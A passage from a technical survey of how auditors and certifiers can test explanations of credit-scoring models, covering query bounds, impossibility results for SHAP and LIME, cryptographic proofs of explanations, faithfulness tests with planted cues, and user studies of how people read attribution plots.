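| None | Any | About (1/ε) × log(1/δ) pairs |
| Nearest counterfactual | Linear | 1 |
| Anchor | Linear, with d inputs | On the order of d × log(1/ε) |
| Decision path | Decision tree | On the order of the number of nodes |

An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "the bank refuses anyone who earns 30,000 euros or less". Suppose the bank looks only at income, and the auditor already knows that more income helps and that Anna, who earns 30,000 euros, was refused. The rule is then true, but the auditor learns nothing new from it about where the threshold lies. In the worst case all anchors are like this, and the auditor needs about as many queries as she would without them. Typical anchors are more useful. On a data set about people's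 incomes, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries with them.

A decision path is the list of tests that a decision tree applied to one applicant. An auditor checking whether the tree uses postcode looks for it on the path. If it isn't there, she changes one of the listed values to send the next application down another branch. She may have to explore the whole tree, but she rarely does. On credit card default data, this method took 54 queries on average to find that a tree with 1,030 nodes used the customer's sex, while random testing took 905.

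The table also shows how much the auditor gains from knowing the type of model. For a linear model with three inputs and ε = 0.01, d × log(1/ε) is about 14, ignoring constants, which is far below 600, and she can achieve this without explanations. But she can't tell from the answers alone that the model is linear, so she has to learn that from the bank's documentation or from someone who has seen the model.

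### The audit with one query

For a linear model, the smallest change to the inputs that turns a refusal into an approval is perpendicular to the decision boundary. The change is therefore parallel to the weight vector, so any input with a weight of zero stays the same.

Anna's income, debt and postcode risk are (−1, 1, 0.5). The nearest approved applicant in Euclidean distance is the average one, (0, 0, 0), so the change is (1, −1, −0.5), exactly half the weights, (2, −2, −1). The postcode entry is not zero, so the auditor answers yes and stops after one query. She has also learned that postcode counts half as much as income or debt. Since the new point lies on the boundary, she knows the bank's entire decision rule. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) reaches the same result for someone copying a model, which explains why a bank might not want to return nearest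 counterfactuals to anyone.

In its actual letter, the bank told Anna that she needed an income of 52,500 euros, a change of (2.25, 0, 0). An auditor who applied the same rule to this change would conclude that neither debt nor postcode matters, when both do. The bank need not have lied, because it measures distance by the sum of the absolute changes, whereas the theorem requires Euclidean distance. Under Euclidean distance, the counterfactual in the letter is 2.25 units away and the nearest is only 1.5. Most software would not meet the theorem's conditions either, because it usually returns a counterfactual that is close but not the closest.

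Yadav and colleagues suggest checking a counterfactual by sampling points closer to the original input. If the model approves any of them, the counterfactual was not the nearest. For the income-only letter, about 7% of the closer points are approvals, so 39 samples would have a 95% chance of including one. The method quickly becomes less effective as the number of input variables grows. With 20 variables and the same two distances, only about one point in 4,000 would be an approval.

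The auditor can also use the letter with less effort. An applicant with Anna's debt and postcode and an income of 52,500 euros scores exactly 0, so any small disadvantage is enough for a refusal. If the auditor resubmits that application with a slightly riskier postcode, the bank refuses it, and she has a responsive pair. A true counterfactual is useful even when it is not the nearest, as long as the auditor treats it as a starting point for questions rather than as the answer.

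An auditor can also search for the nearest counterfactual without the bank's help. In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) give a method for monotone models, in which raising an input never turns an approval into a refusal. The model at Anna's bank is monotone if one reverses the signs of debt and postcode risk. The number of queries to the model grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but exponentially with the distance to the counterfactual. Blanc, Koch and colleagues prove no method can use far fewer queries.

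### Models more complex than lines and small trees

Most models that need explaining are large and nonlinear. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; last revised 30 November 2026) examines what an explanation adds when the model may be much more complicated than a small or linear one.

The definition of an *informative* explanation compares two groups of models of a given type. The first group contains all the models that would give an applicant, Anna, her score, and the second contains only those that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second group can produce fewer patterns of scores than the first on some random sample of other applicants. This is a very weak requirement, because ruling out one possible pattern is enough, however little that helps anyone.

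Many explanations fail even this test.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Local slopes (gradients) | Any differentiable function | The slopes are limited and cannot change abruptly |
| Marginal Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a limit |
| Anchor that has exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a limit |
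| Counterfactual that need not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a limit, or the score cannot change abruptly and the provider reports it for the counterfactual |
| Nearest counterfactual | None of the types above | In all these cases |

The proofs all use the idea that if the model can be arbitrarily complicated, somebody could alter it in a tiny region to produce the explanation in question without changing its output for any other applicant in the sample. The auditor would then learn about only one point from the income-only letter. The bank would lend to someone with Anna's debt and postcode who earned 52,500 euros, but it might refuse the same person with 52,600. A nearest counterfactual, however, covers a region. If the nearest approval is 1.5 units from Anna, the bank refuses everyone closer to her than that.

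Günther and colleagues prove that explanations which are individually uninformative remain uninformative when an auditor collects any finite number of them, because each has to hold only in its own tiny region.

One can object that models fitted to real data rarely have such isolated quirks. The theorems concern what an auditor can rule out with certainty, and a thousand consistent letters may still make some models much more likely than others. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to later work, and their results cover only tabular data. They accept that uninformative explanations can help find bugs. For an audit, the theorems imply that the bank should also disclose a limit on the model's complexity, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and let somebody verify it.

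Being informative isn't sufficient either. If the auditor knows that Anna's bank uses a linear model, the income-only letter is informative because it rules out every linear model that would refuse Anna at an income of 52,500 euros, but it doesn't show whether postcode matters.

### What feature attributions cannot establish

Shapley values assign a number to each input feature, such as postcode. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many models an auditor cannot use this number to determine how the output responds to a small change in postcode.

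The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if it has local accuracy, meaning that its numbers add up to the applicant's score minus the average score. It is *linear* if, for a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's number depends only on that input's curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

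The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The comparison group includes values of the feature outside the range that the auditor is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a few straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Completeness causes this problem, as a model with one input shows. Suppose a bank scores people on income alone, the average score is 0 and Anna scores −2. Completeness then requires her Shapley value for income to be −2. Near Anna's income, between 25,000 and 35,000 euros, the score could rise, fall or stay flat, as long as the scores of richer and poorer applicants bring the average back to 0. The value is −2 in all three cases, so Anna cannot learn from it whether earning another 1,000 euros would raise her score.

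Suppose an auditor has a test that uses only Anna's attributions and flags, with at least 95% probability, any model that responds in some particular way to postcodes near hers. By the general theorem, the test will also wrongly flag some model that ignores changes among those postcodes, again with at least 95% probability. The auditor would do equally well by flagging 95% of models at random.

This is a worst-case result, and the models that defeat a rule might be rare in practice. But in tests on eight standard data sets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on almost all tasks. They also proved that for one family of simple polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models.

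The theorem does not apply if the auditor knows that the model is linear. Anna's marginal Shapley value for postcode is −0.5 and her postcode risk is 0.5 above average, so dividing the first by the second gives the true weight of −1. The theorem also does not apply to plain slopes, because they do not depend on distant applicants. Slopes correctly show whether the output responds to a small enough change, but they can be wrong about a larger one. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and avoids it by giving one number to the whole group.

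Shapley values can still show that a model uses an input. If Anna's marginal Shapley value for postcode is not 0, the model uses postcode somewhere, but a value of 0 does not show that the model ignores it. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model that depends on an input whose SHAP value is 0 for every point in the data. The average over all applicants would also be 0, and an auditor who relied on it would wrongly clear the model.

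This can happen because marginal SHAP values also depend on the model's outputs for artificial applicants, and those outputs can cancel the effect for the real ones. Including the artificial applicants in the average solves the problem. The auditor shuffles each column of the data separately, so that incomes, debts and postcodes are no longer matched, and computes SHAP values for the shuffled rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that an input has a value of 0 for all such combinations exactly when the model ignores it on all of them. A small average also guarantees a small effect. The guarantee extends to KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, even when it is inaccurate.

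Asking the model directly is often simpler. To find out whether the output changes by at least a when one input moves by up to r, the auditor tries n random values in that range. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, Bilodeau and colleagues show that she misses the effect with probability at most

(1 − 2a/(L × r))ⁿ

and never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a = 0.01 and r = 0.05, five evaluations find the effect with 92% probability. Checking ten inputs that may act together takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for more than 90%, since the number grows exponentially. This is expensive for a person filling in forms but cheap for a program connected to the model.

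LIME and SHAP also need many queries to the model. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats each query, a run on a partly masked input, as a message that carries a limited amount of information, so an explanation needs a minimum number of queries to be reliable. In its experiments, regressions that imitate LIME and KernelSHAP needed more queries than the best possible method. An auditor with a fixed number of queries should therefore decide what she wants to know and test that, instead of using them on a general-purpose explanation.

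### When the auditor does not trust the answers

The results above assume truthful answers, but a provider can give misleading explanations. Yadav and colleagues consider two cases. In the first, the bank answers every query from a different model, and the auditor cannot detect this. They suggest that the bank give its model to a trusted third party, who answers the queries instead. In the second, the auditor already knows some real decisions, so the bank may have to report decisions correctly, and she can compare the explanations with those decisions.

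Such checks can require more samples than the explanations save. Suppose a bank states that 97% of the applicants covered by an anchor get the same decision. To estimate that share to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 18,400 samples under the bound that Yadav and colleagues use. The audit with random pairs needed only 600 applications and no explanations. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who thinks the provider is likely to lie to ignore anchors and use random pairs.

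Applicants could also pool their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a consumer group or regulator that collects real applications, decisions and explanations but cannot choose the applications. Each explanation consists of a simple rule and the region where it is supposed to hold. If Anna's letter contains a rule for applicants similar to her, the group can look for those applicants in its collection and count how often the rule gets their decisions wrong.

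They are hard to find. If the smallest region contains a share λ of all applicants, the group needs at least on the order of 1/λ letters. A region that covers one applicant in a thousand requires thousands of letters. With many inputs, the regions can be far smaller. In an example by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg with d inputs, any linear rule either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a share 3^(1 − d) of the data. With three inputs, that share is one applicant in nine. With 20, it is fewer than one in a billion, so the group would need on the order of a billion letters or more, and no bank has that many customers.

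The example is artificial, and the framework leaves out Shapley values, which do not come with a region. It may also still be possible to check a linear model like the one at Anna's bank, where one rule holds everywhere. But for complex models with many inputs, a consumer group cannot verify the letters from the letters and decisions alone, because verification requires more access to the model.

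### Proving that the bank computed an explanation correctly

A supervisor that can inspect the model does not need advanced mathematics, because it can check an explanation by rerunning it. Cryptography can give Anna a similar check without showing her the model.

The method relies on a *commitment* and a *zero-knowledge proof*. A commitment is a short code that the bank computes from its weights and publishes. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later find different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank convince someone that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing anything else about them. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing the check.

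*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses both tools for LIME, which fits a simple model to random variations on one input. For Anna, the procedure would work as follows.

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank commits to its weights and to a secret random number. The structure of the model and the settings of LIME can be public.
2. Anna sends her application with a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine the variations, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
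3. The bank sends back its decision, the LIME slopes and a proof that it used the committed weights throughout.
4. Anna's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

The proof doesn't have to repeat every step of the calculation. To show that the slopes fit the variations well, the bank supplies a provable lower bound on the fitting error. The software only checks that the actual error is close to that bound, which is much less work than finding the best slopes again.

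The experiments used small models, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six trees. The models were trained on three data sets, two of them about credit. For the networks, with 300 variations per explanation, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 kilobytes. Converting the weights to a form that the proof software could handle reduced accuracy by about 1%.

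For applicants like Anna, who have only refusals nearby, ExpProof includes a version that first searches for a point with the opposite decision and explains the model at that point. Generating the proof took nearly five minutes for this version, compared with just over one minute for standard LIME. Either is fast enough for a bank that writes to refused applicants within days.

Proofs take much longer for large models. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system needed 147.7 seconds to prove the generation of 64 tokens (short pieces of text) that the same machine had produced in under a tenth of a second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a proving time of 803 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters processing 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proofs for 300 variations of a prompt of this length would take almost three days, not counting any proof about LIME's own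 calculation.

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged that the proofs would need further research before anyone could use them with the most advanced models. That judgement may soon be out of date, since *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, from November, also lists a system that handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on a single processor. Checking only a sample of the work can also save time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value in the network, and the verifier follows a random path back from the output, checking that the values along it agree with the weights.

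Even a complete proof covers only the statement being proved. ExpProof proves that the bank ran LIME as agreed on the model it committed to, but not that LIME describes that model faithfully, that the bank trained the model properly, or that the bank entered Anna's income correctly.

A proof that the model gives the same decision everywhere within some distance of an input would help more. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes such proofs for networks that are kept hidden. If Anna's bank proved that it refuses everyone less than 1.5 units from her, and named the average applicant as someone it would approve, she would know that this was the nearest counterfactual. An auditor who knew that the model was linear could then carry out the one-query audit without trusting the bank. However, the counterfactual would reveal the weights that the proof keeps secret.

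## Tests of explanation methods against known answers

A proof that the bank ran LIME correctly doesn't show that LIME is faithful to the model. To test faithfulness, researchers use cases where they know part of the answer in advance. If they scramble a model, explanations of it should change. If they train a model to rely on a false cue, explanations should reveal the cue. Deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest should change the output a lot, and running the same method twice should give the same result. Most of the original experiments used image classifiers, so they are weaker evidence about loan models.

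### Scrambling the model

An explanation program could rank each applicant's inputs by their distance from the average without using the bank's model. Anna is 1 unit from the average on income, 1 on debt and 0.5 on postcode risk, so the program would list income and debt first and postcode last. Her Shapley values give the same order, so the list alone wouldn't reveal the problem. A tester can expose it by replacing the model's weights with arbitrary ones, such as 0.5, −0.5 and −4. Anna's Shapley values then become −0.5, −0.5 and −2, which puts postcode first, but the program still puts it last because its ranking doesn't depend on the model.

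In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

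Plain gradients (the local slopes for each pixel) passed, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map. Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights were scrambled. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in its map after several rounds of scrambling, but the correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the comparison included the signs of the values.

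Later work cast considerable doubt on the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided BackProp passes on images containing several objects. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that random noise scores extremely well, because two unrelated noisy maps never resemble each other. It also explained why a good map should stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, randomizing the upper layers can't make the lake affect the output.

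A method that fails a scrambling test on one task may still be sensitive to the model on another, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out. Recent papers tend to use scrambling as one diagnostic among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for maps from one of its own methods before and after scrambling. Whether a method passes can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after scrambling, which would suggest a clear failure. But the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

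Bordt and colleagues tested SHAP explanations on tabular data, the kind banks use. They trained one classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. An auditor shown one plausible bar chart of SHAP values could not have known whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

### Planting a false cue

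Scrambling can expose a method that ignores the model, but an auditor also wants to know whether a method would find a particular fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built faults into networks. They took hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, added a cue to the images of one class, and trained networks on the results. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched. They called a network flawed if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

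The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match. A good method would score high on the flawed network and close to 0 on the normal one, which ignores the tag.

| Method | Hands, flawed | Hands, normal | Dogs, flawed | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
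| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods found the tag when the network used it, but they also pointed to it when the network did not use it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the network that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may never look at an image that contains one. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For the flawed classifier, people who had not heard about the cue gave a median rating of 3 when shown any of three kinds of explanation and 4 when shown none. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among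 people who knew about possible cues and used TCAV, which measures how much a network responds to a concept that the user supplies.

The conclusion about unknown cues is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be effective at finding them. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested classifiers that take both an image and text as input. Its method measures how much each prediction depends on the image and how much on the text, then flags predictions that differ from the usual pattern in a reference population. At the stricter of two thresholds, it flagged every case with a planted image cue and 73.8% of those with a planted line of text, with no false alarms. The looser threshold detected 81.0% of the text cues but also flagged 4.4% of clean cases on one data set and 6.7% on the other.

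These are good results, and nobody had to describe the cue to the program. But if most of the reference population also had the cue, a prediction based on it would look normal. A bank whose past loans all reflect the same bias would have this problem.

Newer experiments also vary the strength of the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a patch on a growing share of the training images in one class and found that its explanations pointed to the patch more as that share rose. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses eleven such shares, from 0% to 100%, and checks whether the importance given to real concepts falls as the model stops relying on them. Varying the strength makes the test more demanding, because a method that always highlights bright patches would find the cue at every level. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) replaces inspection of single images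 with statistical tests over a whole data set, which are closer to what an auditor needs.

### Deleting the important inputs

In a deletion test, the tester removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. This doesn't require a specially trained model. But a model with three inputs needs three values, so the tester has to replace a removed input with another value, and the result depends on which value they choose. Replacing Anna's income with the average raises her score from −4.5 to −2.5, a change of +2. Replacing it with 0 euros lowers her score to −10.5, a change of −6.

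*XU-RS* (2026) warns that a more complex model's output may also change because the altered applicant is unlike anyone in the training data, rather than because the original value was important. One remedy is to delete the top-ranked inputs from the training data and train a new model. If the new model predicts much worse, those inputs contained useful information. But this test reveals little about an input with a close substitute. If the bank deleted postcode and the new model used distance to the nearest branch instead, accuracy might hardly fall, even though the old model had relied on postcode. The tester also examines a different model from the one that refused Anna.

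Deletion tests and scrambling tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test that covered parts of images with blurred copies, which look less strange than blank patches, and found that Guided BackProp clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. A certificate stating that an explanation method "passed a faithfulness test" would therefore mean little unless it named the test.

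### Repeating the run and changing the method

The easiest test is to repeat a run. LIME can give different numbers the second time because it varies the inputs at random. The numbers stay the same for Anna's score, because the model is linear, but if LIME explains the decision instead, the slopes depend on which few approvals appear among the random variations. Sovrano and colleagues rated the stability of methods from the literature, but a certifier can measure it for the bank's own model in minutes. She should use new random seeds, because a bank could have tried twenty and stored the one whose result it liked.

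Different explanation methods can disagree even after random variation has been reduced. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees cared whether two explanations listed the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs, but not about the exact numbers. The researchers used these concerns to define six measures of agreement. For example, *feature agreement* is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only the shared inputs that have the same position in both.

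They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They raised the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, which took 3,000 variations of each person's record for LIME on the tabular data. On a neural network for the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for several people. Disagreement was stronger for loan applicants, whose records have 20 inputs instead of seven. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

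Some of this disagreement occurs even when both methods are correct. LIME gives Anna's income a slope of +2, because more income would raise her score. SHAP gives it −2, because her low income reduced her score. The sign measure counts these explanations as conflicting. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that many reported disagreements are of this kind. It proposes checking, in order, whether two methods explain the same output, use the same comparison group and have small enough sampling errors, and counting only the disagreements that remain as real. This survey corrects the interpretation of the 2022 results, but a bank can still choose which correct explanation to send. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also notes that explanation methods for text often diverge on the same input.

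Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which one they would rely on. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. Of their reasons, 33% concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, 32% were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data. The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no way of resolving disagreements. It comes from a question about daily work that only 14 people answered. Seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no solution and two used a measure of faithfulness.

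Choosing between explanations by intuition is particularly risky in an audit, because if a model has learned something it shouldn't, the correct explanation may look the least plausible. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar results, but this wouldn't necessarily help, because the methods could all leave out the same input.

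### Counterfactuals that are true but don't last

A counterfactual is easier to check than a list of important inputs. Running the bank's model once with an income of 52,500 euros shows whether it would approve Anna. But the model would also approve her at her present income if her debt were 3,000 euros. If the bank's software chooses at random between these equally good changes, it could advise her to earn more one time and to reduce her debt the next.

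The number of possible counterfactuals can grow quickly with more inputs. In a 20-input data set of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A tester can measure the instability by running the search several times per applicant and counting how often it returns the same inputs. Shuffled labels could serve as a further test. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a catalogue of evaluation methods, researchers have reported that test only for feature attributions, but it could work for any kind of explanation whose results can be compared.

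Counterfactuals can also stop working when the model changes. Suppose the bank refits its model and the weight on income falls from 2 to 1.9. Anna, who has found a job that pays exactly 52,500 euros, now scores −0.125, and the bank refuses her again. In an experiment by Bordt and colleagues, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one type of model also worked for another type trained on the same loan data. A monthly refit changes a model much less than switching to another type does, so that figure doesn't show how many counterfactuals would stop working at a real bank. The bank could measure this by applying the changes named in last year's letters to last year's applications and scoring them with this year's model.

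The bank could also build in a margin. If the letter named an income of 55,000 euros and Anna reached it, she would score 0.5 on the old model and 0.35 on the new one, so she would get the loan under either. But the bank would be telling her to earn 2,500 euros more than she needed at the time. It would have to explain that the figure includes a margin, because otherwise the letter would misstate the threshold.

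### When the bank chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues reject local explanations for disputes like Anna's because the bank has so much freedom in choosing them. They identify four choices that shape a local explanation: the method, its settings, the comparison data and the exact form of the model. The last is the hardest to check. On a diabetes data set, they trained two types of model that agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for a patient on whom the models agreed. A bank could choose between two equally accurate models partly because the explanations for one suit it better, and inspecting the explanation software would not reveal this.

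They also argue that an examiner can rule out explanations that have nothing to do with the model, but that there is no fact about which of two reasonable explanations is "more correct". She must be able to run the model to check even basic consistency, and with that access she can test it for discrimination herself and ignore the bank's explanations.

The planted-cue experiments support this. The researchers knew without any explanation method that their networks were flawed, because they had added the tag and watched the predictions change. The saliency maps were most useful to someone who already suspected the tag and could have run the same test. But the paper's evidence consists of small examples that show how much freedom a lender has, not how often lenders abuse it. Anna can't run the model either. Even if an examiner finds no discrimination, she is entitled to know how the bank used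 her data.

One response is to settle on the explanation method and its settings before anyone applies. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for this, which includes the exact output explained, the comparison data, the random seeds, the result of a scrambling test and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. Settling these in advance prevents the bank from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant, but the bank could still choose a convenient model. Sokol and Flach's fact sheet for explanation methods includes a question that would help with this, about whether an explanation stays the same across different models trained on the same data.

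Another reply is to use models that people can read without a separate explanation method. In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue that policy makers should distinguish such models from those explained afterwards, especially where the stakes are high. They run a start-up with its own technique for explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in this distinction. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposed interests. Anna's bank has a readable formula and can still leave postcode out of her letter, so readability helps her only if she can see the formula.

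An examiner's strongest reply is to test behaviour directly. She can change only the postcodes and count how many decisions change, and the count won't depend on which explanation or comparison group the bank chose. But she learns only about what she thinks to test, and the test doesn't produce a letter for Anna. A certifier who has to judge the letters will still need to test the explanation method.

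### What a certifier could require today

Without waiting for a standard, a certifier could ask Anna's bank for the following.

| Requirement | What the bank files | What the certifier does |
|---|---|---|
| A named method | Marginal Shapley values of the score, computed exactly, with the software version | Recomputes a sample of letters from the log |
| Fixed settings | The comparison group and the rule for choosing which reasons to mention, dated before the first application | Checks that every logged explanation used them |
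| Reported stability | How often an applicant's main reasons stay the same with new seeds and after a refit | Repeats the runs with her own seeds |
| A planted-cue test | How often explanations name a cue that the model uses, and one that it ignores | Chooses the cue |

For the planted-cue test, the certifier could add an invented "campaign code" to a copy of the bank's training data and give one code mainly to borrowers who defaulted. The bank then trains a copy of its model on these data. She first adds that code to approved applications to confirm that the model then refuses many of them, and then counts how many refusal letters mention the code. A second copy of the model, trained on data with randomly assigned codes, shows how often letters cite the code when the model doesn't use it. This check matters as much as the first, because the saliency maps often highlighted a tag that the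 network wasn't using.

The bank shouldn't know the code in advance, or it could adjust the letters to mention the code. *AllotNet* (2026), which checks a readable model against effects planted in synthetic data, fixed its pass marks before training and withheld any marks that would reveal the size of an effect. The certifier should also try a cue spread thinly over several inputs, the tabular counterpart of the blurred background, which every saliency method struggled to reveal. Auditors of language models plant flaws for similar reasons.

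These tests use copies of the model, and the live model may behave differently. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which concerns a way of reading a network's neurons, would therefore require a new "licence" for each new model. The licence involves two pass-or-fail tests of whether the reading differs from what chance or the arithmetic alone would produce, and seven measurements that the user must report. A bank that refits its model every month could automate the equivalent checks and run them before using each new version.

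## Experiments on how people use explanations

A bank could meet all of the certifier's requirements and still send letters that people misunderstand, because the certifier's tests only compare an explanation with the model. To find out how people understand an explanation, researchers have to show it to them and measure what they do next. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a systematic review of such experiments, started from 26,290 records and included 229.

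The results depend heavily on the measure. Suppose a loan officer at Anna's bank sees a chart of Anna's Shapley values next to the score of −4.5. A researcher could measure

- satisfaction or trust, by asking the officer to rate the chart or the model;
- understanding, by asking her what the model would do with another applicant;
- performance, by checking whether her own decisions are right more often with the chart;
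- over-reliance, by counting how often she follows the model when it is wrong.

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) lists trust, task performance and the user's mental model among the measures in use. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) argues that studies should concentrate on the understanding people gain. Ratings are the easiest of these measures to collect, so they are the ones a bank is most likely to have on file.

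### Developers

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well data scientists, who should be the best readers of attribution plots, could read them. They used US census data on people's incomes and deliberately introduced flaws that occur in practice. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

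Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model trained on it. Some used SHAP plots, and the others used plots of a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. They answered questions about six common problems and recognised 2.5 of them on average. Only four noticed that something was wrong with age. One saw the jump and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The eleven still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

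Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real plots, and the others saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score axis meant on a plot of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought the axis showed the model's prediction.

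Explaining an axis in writing is harder than using it, so the 5.6% may be too low. People who saw the false plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they considered it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, only 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness low. People with more machine learning experience gave lower ratings, as did those who read the plots more accurately. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a note in the bank's file saying that a developer reviewed the SHAP plots and found nothing unusual.

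Participants read the GAM plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, which seems to favour readable models. But *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found in four experiments with 3,800 people that a readable model can also make its users less alert. Its participants were members of the public, so this is only indirect evidence about developers.

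Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some could see its formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight. The two versions almost always made the same predictions. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, though doing so would have made them more accurate.

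One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The effect was small. Based on the reported test statistics, it accounted for about 1% of the variation between participants in the first experiment and about 3% in a second with prices closer to the US average.

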